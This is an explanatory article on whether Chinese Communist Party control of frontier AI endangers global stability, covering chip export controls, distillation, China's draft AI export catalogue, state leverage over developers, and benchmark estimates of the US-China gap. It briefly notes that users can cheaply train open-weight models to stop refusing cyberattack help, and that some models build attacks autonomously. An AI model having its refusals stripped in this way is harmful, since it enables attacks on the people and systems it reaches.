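# Chinese Communist Party control of advanced AI as a risk to global stability

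## The worry and the argument behind it

The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) directs China's government and armed forces. Many governments and analysts, especially in the United States, argue that the world would be less stable if the Party controlled the most capable artificial intelligence. They fear that a party that faces no competitive elections or independent courts could hold AI powerful enough to shift the balance of power between states. It might use such systems to overtake rival armed forces, break into foreign power grids and banks, or watch whole populations with few human police. Critics contest almost every step of this argument. Many people in the debate have a stake in it, including AI companies that compete with Chinese ones, chipmakers that want to sell to China, and officials of the US and Chinese governments.

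### Terms and actors

The U.S.-China Commission, which advises Congress on China, thought the vocabulary difficult enough to need a glossary, which it announced in *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026). Most of the debate depends on a few terms.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training until the model produces useful text, code or actions. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, from thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months. Serving the finished model to users takes further compute. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that compute is the most important ingredient of frontier AI. It says that capability has risen with compute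 for more than a decade, and that researchers need compute even to discover methods that might reduce how much they use.

Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others release open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, among the American firms using Chinese open-weight models, and lists customer assistance, coding and stocktaking among the uses. Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can train it to stop refusing requests such as help with a cyberattack. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese open-weight models with the House select committee on the Party, put the cost of removing the refusals from one recent model at a few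 thousand dollars of compute.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model gains some of the older one's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies that, according to Anthropic and the House investigators, used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale. Distillation can also benefit armed forces. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence.

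Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, technology or services abroad. The United States uses them to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. For years the controls covered chip sales but not remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips in a data centre outside China, for example in Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued rules against that practice only in November 2026, according to *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026).

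The main Chinese actors are the Party, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which formally belongs to the Party and not the state, and a group of private and listed companies. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers seven leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. ByteDance, which created TikTok, also builds large models. Their chief American rivals are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Nvidia and AMD design the chips that most of these companies want, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines that TSMC relies on. Huawei and Cambricon make Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Nvidia has a financial interest in the outcome. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the third quarter of 2026,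 Stan reports, before it stopped shipping them.

### How the worry formed

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan that called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, says the 2030 goal comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject.

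The first sweeping American response came in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, went much further. Its leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant systems that match or exceed human abilities. Official Washington had until then mostly discussed AI as one technology among several, but the Commission treated AGI as a prize that one country would win.

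In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On tests of mathematics and coding, it came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. Alarmed investors sold Nvidia shares, and the company lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. Many in Washington had assumed that the chip controls would keep Chinese developers well behind. After R1, some concluded that the controls did not work and others that they had loopholes that needed closing, and both groups still cite the model.

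Events in 2026 made the worry more concrete. In April Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected partners. The model could find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argued in May that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer was reporting by September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which anyone could download, could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's.

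### Official assessments

Director of National Intelligence Gabbard presented the US intelligence agencies' joint annual assessment for 2026 to the House intelligence committee (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). She said that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. The agencies also judge that China is building forces able to seize Taiwan if necessary, but that it probably prefers to set the conditions for peaceful unification. They treat AI as worsening other threats, in weapons design, targeting and cyber operations, and do not forecast that China will dominate through it.

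The agencies' 2024 assessment warned that governments would use generative AI to repress critics abroad, but the 2026 edition has no meaningful discussion of disinformation or the spread of autocracy, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes. The same article attributes an AI-assisted extortion campaign of August 2025 to China. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026) does not support that attribution, since it refers only to "cyber actors" and names no country.

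The Department of Defense sent Congress its latest annual survey of China's armed forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), just before Christmas 2025. According to the passages in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), officials wrote that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models. They listed military uses for such models: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions, and tailoring false content for influence campaigns. Companies' technology reaches the military through military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology and firms serve the armed forces and vice versa. These findings describe 2024, so they are already dated in a fast-moving field.

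The U.S.-China Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights", meaning everything from the silicon to the finished model. According to Stan, the report found that the PLA was trying to get round export controls to obtain the best chips, and that China had a large shortage of compute, mainly because of those controls. The report's recommendations are narrower than the Manhattan Project the Commission proposed in 2024. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists among them independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses, and a requirement that chip exporters show that sales to China take no production capacity away from American buyers.

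Two days later the House committees published the results of their seven-month investigation. They compare what is happening to the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose cheap equipment spread through rural American networks despite a congressional warning in 2012. Congress eventually had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that AI models are harder to remove than radio masts, because companies rename them, adapt them and build them into other products. It adds that Beijing has sought dependence on Chinese technology, and quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

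Other governments have issued warnings too, most of them about DeepSeek. In February 2025 Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove the company's products. That July the Czech cyber security agency issued a formal warning, citing weak data protection and the Chinese state's legal power over the company, and the government barred the products from public administration. In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported that five Chinese AI applications collected too much personal data and gave answers that followed Beijing's political line, including on the status of Taiwan. All three governments were concerned with data, security and influence, and said little about a shift in the world balance of power, which preoccupies American officials.

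### The argument in seven premises

People who hold the full view seldom lay it out in order. Put together from their writings, it runs as follows.

1. **The Party can command what Chinese developers build.** CNAS bases its whole analysis on this point: a party that tolerates no independent centres of power can turn a private company's model into an instrument of the state, whatever the company's founders want.
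2. **Chinese developers are at or near the frontier.** If they were many years behind, Party control over them would matter much less.
3. **A lead at the frontier brings great and perhaps lasting power.** Better AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. It also helps to build the next generation of AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, so that a small lead might grow.
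4. **That power endangers peace.** It could tempt its holder to attack, for instance across the Taiwan Strait, or frighten others into acting before they fall too far behind.
5. **The Party would use it worse than others would.** Authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, who are costly and sometimes refuse orders. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove that limit, and points to the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang as an early version.
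6. **Denying China compute keeps it behind at a bearable cost.** China cannot yet make enough good chips itself, so the countries that can make them hold a lever. The costs to weigh against this are lost sales, Chinese retaliation and a stronger push by Beijing to build its own industry.
7. **Staying ahead leaves room for caution.** A developer with a comfortable lead can afford to test a model before release. One with a rival a few weeks behind may not dare to.

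The first five premises describe a danger and the last two propose a remedy, and a reader may accept the danger but think the remedy useless or harmful. As Chinese models get closer to American ones, the danger also looks more urgent, but the case that denying compute has worked looks weaker. Anthropic answers that the controls are sound and that Chinese developers have kept up through gaps in them, using smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Whether that answer holds depends on how much of China's progress those routes explain.

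### Who holds all of it, and who holds parts

Anthropic comes closest to making the whole argument. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its restrictions, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies use the time to set rules and to bargain with Beijing over safety from a position of strength. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, but the Party has adopted them faster across the economy and the army, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the developing world. The company wants tighter chip controls, penalties for covert distillation and a push to export American AI. It says that it respects Chinese researchers and favours safety talks with them. Two of its three proposals would directly weaken its competitors, which is a reason to check its facts against other sources, though it does not make the reasoning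 wrong.

J. Michael Waller, a former CIA operative, takes a harder line in *Code and Country*, a November 2025 report for the Center for Security Policy. According to The Center Square's summary, Waller argues that Party control of AI would threaten American sovereignty and global stability, and that Beijing could shape how people and machines think if it sets the technical and ethical standards. He thinks the Party's doctrine makes peaceful coexistence impossible. But he gives little weight to the premise about caution. He praises the Trump administration for dropping the 2023 oversight rules in favour of speed, whereas Anthropic wants a lead partly so that developers can go slower.

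Analysts at CNAS accept the claims about Party control, danger and misuse, but do not frame the problem as a race. They sort the risks into military and cyber, "cognitive" (censorship, surveillance, propaganda and espionage) and economic. These risks reach other countries either because the Party uses the systems itself or because the models spread abroad and create dependence without any action by Beijing. The analysts focus on whether a Chinese model can run a cyber campaign or suppress dissent at scale, even if an American model could do it better. They argue that a policy built on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. Their six recommendations therefore deal with testing, security alerts, public reporting and work with allies, and do not depend on the United States holding any particular lead.

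Opinion within the U.S.-China Commission has varied. Its 2025 report, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), contains one of the plainest official statements that leadership brings lasting power: whoever leads "will control the encryption of the digital economy". But that sentence is about quantum computing, with AI added in brackets. *Two Loops* (2026), a Commission research paper from March 2026, argues that even successful controls on training chips might not stop China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing, because open models need less compute to deploy and Chinese factories that use them generate industrial data that no competitor has.

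Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution accepts that China is a serious competitor but doubts that it has the same goal as the United States. Chan (2026) told the House select committee in April that Chinese policymakers are pursuing every layer of the technology, from chips to applications, and that AGI is not their goal. If he is right, the idea of a race to build one decisive technology describes American ambitions better than Chinese ones. The US government has not settled on a remedy. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between trading the controls away in deals with Beijing and enforcing them seriously. They think a course between the two is more likely than either.

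## What Party control over AI companies means

The argument's first premise is that the Party can command what Chinese developers build. "Control" can mean at least five things: owning part of a company, having a legal right to its help, pressuring the people who run it, deciding what it may release or export, or buying from it for the army. A state can have some of these powers without the others. For example, Beijing has stopped one AI company from selling itself to an American buyer, but that does not show that officials choose what its engineers train.

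### Shares and takeovers

The state is usually a minor shareholder in the leading private developers. In 2021 a company whose backers included the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, gaining the right to appoint one of its three directors. These holdings, known as golden shares, let officials hear about a company's plans early and object to them. They do not give the state a majority, and this one does not extend to ByteDance's parent company in the Cayman Islands. Funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai invested in Zhipu in 2025, which gives local officials a financial interest in the company but not control of it.

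Beijing has shown more power over companies by controlling who may buy them than by owning shares in them. Manus, which makes an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), started in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, reports that several ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. It says that in April 2026 the state planning commission's investment-review office prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, despite the move to Singapore, and that in August Manus announced it was independent again. Since 1 July 2026, Chinese companies have also had to follow new State Council rules on investment abroad, which Rong describes as control over AI firms'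 physical location and shareholdings.

### Legal duties to help

American officials most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. People who obstruct the agencies risk up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime.

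The duty has formal limits. It concerns intelligence work, so companies do not have to hand over everything they make as a matter of routine, and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights of people and organisations. In 2018 Huawei used a legal opinion to argue to American regulators that Chinese law could not force it to plant back doors in its equipment. But a company has no independent court to turn to if officials read the law more broadly than its lawyers do. Companies must also keep requests secret, so outsiders cannot count them. The law is therefore good evidence of what officials could demand from an AI developer, but not of what they have demanded so far.

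Under China's 2021 rules on software flaws, a company that makes network products must report a flaw in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. People who discover flaws may not share unpublished details with foreign organisations, except the product's maker. These rules give the state early knowledge of weaknesses that it could help repair or use in an attack. They don't give it a right to the tools used to find the flaws, and they predate AI models that can find serious flaws on their own.

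### Party cells and passports

Under the Party's constitution, any workplace with three or more full members must form a Party organisation, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, the Party organisation passes on policy, recruits members and lets the Party see what happens inside the firm, but it has no formal role in major decisions and cannot overrule the chief executive.

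Officials can press harder on individuals. Chinese law allows them to stop citizens from leaving the country if they judge that the trip could harm national security or interests. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Jack Ma's payments company, Ant Group, ten days after he had criticised them in a speech. Founders who saw this happen may do what officials want without being asked. This makes informal influence hard to measure, since it leaves few orders or refusals to study. It probably works better at keeping people quiet and in the country than at steering technical research, which officials would have to understand in detail.

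### Permission to release a product

China has required companies to clear public chatbots with regulators since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI services took effect. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators may ask where the training data came from and how the system works. The measures also require companies to keep output in line with "core socialist values", a requirement that is the legal basis for the political censorship in Chinese models.

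These measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model, test it and use it internally without asking the internet regulator. In July 2026 China introduced more rules for products, covering AI ethics, agents and AI that imitates people. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees them as a move from broad principles to detailed, risk-based regulation. Until autumn 2026, though, officials had no comparable list of which AI models could leave the country.

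### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed such a list as a revision to a catalogue that China has kept since 2001. The catalogue divides technologies into those nobody may export and those that need a licence. In August 2020, while Washington was trying to force a sale of TikTok, officials had already revised it to add the recommendation technology on which the app depends. The July 2025 revision added several battery technologies, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, interprets that as confidence that China leads the world in them.

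Announcement No. 48 covers 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Across the three fields the ministries would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for 26. The main AI items, as Rong, Xinhua (the state news agency) and a state-linked commentary describe them, are these:

| Field | Export banned | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models that used at least 10^26 operations in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten |
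| Agents | High-performance agents built only or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Among others, agents that plan chains of 20 or more steps, work in groups of 60 or more, or handle 200 or more outside tools, with minimum scores for accuracy |
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software flaws |
| Chips and clusters | None | Design of AI chips; fast connections between the chips or machines of a large cluster |

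Chinese data law distinguishes "core data", which bears on national security and the basic workings of the economy, from the less sensitive "important data". A model's core technology falls under the licence rule if it meets any one of the three tests. The 10^26 figure is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach it after running continuously for about 116 days.

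Several current models pass the size test. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, and Rong adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small to pass, but it ranks in the top ten. Most of these models would still be exempt from the licence rule, because the ministries exclude technology that is already public. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open releases would receive an automatic licence. ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model, so it would not be exempt.

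Whether a Chinese company needs a licence to offer a restricted AI model abroad depends partly on how it provides the model. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that a company may continue to sell foreigners online access, through an app or a programming interface, without a technology export licence. Installing the model on a foreign customer's own computers would count as an export. If the Chinese company installs it on its own cloud servers abroad, it can expect an automatic licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, points out that these rules could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep growing overseas while Beijing sees more of what they transfer.

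Under a part of the announcement that took effect immediately, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting a listed technology, even if they had already begun the transfer. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership, and in other cases the ministry specifies. The company must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use, and at what expected price. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list and bears the risk of being wrong.

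The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries appear not to have published a final version by early December. The registration duty therefore still applies, and the thresholds remain proposals.

This control appears to leave companies some room. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered, then released technology openly and licensed it abroad. The commentary appeared a week after the announcement, so registration cannot have held them up for long. The account has an interest in calming foreign customers, and *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) repeats its message that business can go on "as usual". Two Beijing lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft also told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had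 adjusted technical items since an earlier version and adopted many of the companies' suggestions.

But the talks seem to have begun with something stricter than the draft. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that people in the industry had warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls. Even under the milder draft, officials who grant a licence automatically this year can stop doing so next year. Yuyuan Tantian openly says the longer-term aim is to be able to identify and cut off transfers that endanger national security, and to gain a larger say in international rules.

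The draft promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that Beijing proposed. This weakens the account's contrast between China's technical criteria and an American habit of sorting countries into friends and rivals. The catalogue controls what leaves China, and it gives nobody in the Party the power to tell Moonshot what to build next.

### Selling to the army

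Companies can also serve the state as suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Established defence companies were the leading suppliers, but newer vendors and research institutes also played a significant part. A contract does not show that a company was forced to sell to the armed forces, and published notices leave out secret purchases.

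The army can also obtain technology without a contract with its maker. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, stated in August 2025 that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that others had made the military versions of its machines. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, accepts that this is close to the truth and sees it as the problem, arguing that the Party brought the army to Unitree through channels that needed neither an order nor the company's consent. American lists of suspect companies do not distinguish between companies that work with the army and those whose technology reaches it this way. When the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, Beijing called the list discriminatory. Two weeks later, according to CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies trade controls, China barred exports of goods with military uses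 to ten American companies and banned the products of 46 from government purchasing.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks all this makes China worse than the United States at turning civilian technology into military strength. According to the summary of his research project on the Wilson Center's *Jeffrey Ding* page, American policymakers increasingly agree that China has a decisive advantage here, while Chinese assessments describe a vast gap in America's favour. Ding built a four-channel measure of how efficiently each country shares technologies, facilities and people between industry and the armed forces. He reports in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that by this measure China "lags significantly behind the U.S." His paper was still awaiting publication in *Security Studies*.

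Ding's finding weakens the claim that China's army can draw on the country's economy at will, but it leaves open whether the same limits would apply to one exceptional model. An army that is slow to adopt cloud computing across thousands of units may still be quick to give a single cyber tool to a few dozen specialists. A lag also does not mean that Beijing has given up. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article from The Diplomat reposted by QOSHE, argues that officials stopped using the phrase "military-civil fusion" because it annoyed Washington, but kept the policy.

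### If a Chinese developer had built Mythos first

Anthropic claims that the Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview. One way to test whether these powers would have given it that access is to suppose that Zhipu had built such a flaw-finding model in early 2026 and kept it private while deciding what to do.

The chatbot rules would not have required Zhipu to announce the model, because the company was not offering it to the public. The registration duty did not yet exist, and even now it covers transfers abroad, not training. Officials might well have heard of the model anyway, through a Party cell, a state investor or meetings like those Reuters reported in July. The intelligence agencies could then have asked for help under the 2017 law. Zhipu would have had no real hope of resisting in court and no free press to complain to.

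The software flaws a model finds are a separate question from the model itself. Ding grants that the claim has "some validity" because of the 2021 reporting rules, but doubts that they settle it. A study Ding quotes found that the rules do not make clear who counts as a provider of network products, or how serious a flaw must be before someone has to report it. A laboratory whose model finds flaws in other companies' software may not count as a provider. The study also cast doubt on whether the industry ministry could handle the number of reports the rules seem to require, and a model like Mythos would make that problem much worse. It also found that Chinese researchers still help disclose flaws.

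Officials have already read the rules broadly in a doubtful case, however. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used all over the internet, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well, even though Alibaba had not made Log4j. Other companies could conclude that they should report flaws to the ministry even when it is unclear whether the rules require it.

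Zhipu's later release of an open-weight model with reportedly comparable attack capabilities suggests the opposite. A state determined to keep such a model for itself would hardly have let the company publish it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because officials may have had the model for weeks before its release, and American companies had the same ability by then, so secrecy offered less advantage. The October draft might restrict a similar release, because it would require a licence for AI that helps to find flaws and ban AI that writes malicious code.

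Ding also questions how much first access would be worth. He notes that when Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos on its own code, many of its systems proved to be fairly well protected already. Even if this makes early access less dangerous, Anthropic seems to be right that the Party could have had the model early if it had known about it and asked. The claim that the Party certainly would have been first assumes that officials learn quickly what a laboratory has, which the published rules do not guarantee.

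### American power over developers

The United States government also intervenes in its AI companies, and in June 2026 it went further than anything in China's October draft. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented. The order covered access to the models as well as the models themselves, and it applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models. The department later allowed their release to certain trusted partners, then revoked the order. The models returned on 1 July, and a Shenzhen government trade bulletin listed the reversal among its main items on 6 July.

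Washington's action compares poorly with Announcement No. 48. Beijing consulted companies for months, published numerical thresholds, invited comments for 30 days and did not restrict ordinary online access, whereas Washington wrote to one company and cut off its foreign users. The two governments also use the same measure. The Biden administration set 10^26 operations as the threshold for reporting duties in 2023 and for export controls on closed models in January 2025. It exempted open-weight models from those controls, as Beijing now broadly proposes to do. The Trump administration has since dropped both the reporting duties and the export controls.

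The US government also wants early access to AI models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework, together with the order to Anthropic and a government request that led OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, amounts to a licensing system in practice. If a government's having first access is dangerous in itself, the American arrangement is dangerous too. People who worry only about the Party would therefore need to show that something restrains Washington but not Beijing.

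The main difference between American and Chinese technology companies is probably the freedom to refuse their government's demands. In 2016 Apple declined to write software that would unlock a dead attacker's iPhone for the FBI. It publicly fought the court order until the FBI found another way in and dropped the case. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measure, although an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel one. Anthropic lost government business, but its executives remained free and kept criticising the policy. No leading Chinese developer has publicly fought the security services in this way. Chinese companies can sue government agencies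 over ordinary decisions, but the Party supervises the judges who hear the cases.

The press and elections add to this. Lawyers and journalists could criticize the June letter in detail within weeks, and Congress can change the law behind it. These checks are incomplete. American intelligence agencies can secretly compel communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages, subject to a special court that meets in private. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for early access. American checks also protect Americans best. The order of 12 June was aimed at foreigners, who have no vote in the United States and little standing in its courts. A company in Brazil or India that had built its product on Fable was lucky that the order lasted less than three weeks.

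## How Chinese AI compares with American AI

The argument's second premise is that Chinese developers are at or near the frontier. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American models on sale. China is much further behind in chips, where Huawei's output of processing power is only a few per cent of Nvidia's. Adoption is harder to judge, because the Chinese government's count of users is more than double a leading foreign count.

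### How test scores become months

Estimates of the gap in months start from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that testers can mark automatically. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), a testing unit in the US Commerce Department, uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed results.

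CAISI rates AI models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

The next step is to find out when American models were at the Chinese model's level. Developers release models at intervals, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score. Counting from the nearest American model above that score makes the gap look too short, and counting from the nearest one below makes it look too long. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. CAISI also does this and gets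 a gap of about eight months.

The research institute Epoch AI has its own index, which shows how unstable estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models are. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored slightly less about four months earlier, and OpenAI's o3 slightly more about three months earlier, so China was three or four months behind. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's flagship models of late 2025 scored no higher than Qwen3, which put the gap back at around eight months. Since 2023, the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, averaging seven.

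The margin of error is also wide. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3's score spans 6.5 points, which equals more than five months of progress, since the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. The choice of method matters as much. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, report an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models since January 2026. They convert this to a lag of four months, but dividing 8 points by 14 points a year gives about seven months. Their comparison is not strictly between China and the United States, but Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models of 2026.

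### Estimates for the newest models

Opinions varied most about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites in tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put it at a minimum of four months and probably six, because the model's benchmark results overstate its practical performance. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, also suspects in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned the model to the tests.

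Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, gave Kimi K3 57 points on its index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max got 56, level with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. The comparison in Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, puts DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro at 53. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 reached 60 the same month, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the two August reports imply different scores, 51 and 53, for Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2.

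These scores date from the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November, but their scores cannot be compared directly with those from August because Artificial Analysis changed its index in October. The gap may be growing again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that it could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

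Some estimates use percentages, which make the two countries look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 per cent. Such figures can hide large differences in ability, because two models that solve nearly all of an easy test will have close scores even if one is far better at harder work.

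### CAISI's capability tests

CAISI has published the most detailed comparisons. It is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek study in September 2025, the commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its set of tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, and some of the tests are private, so developers could not have trained their models on them.

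The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its study of the model that Zhipu released in June.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| Building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21 | Not tested | 38 | 41 | 57 |
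| Hacking puzzles | 39 | 32 (estimated) | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| School competition mathematics | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
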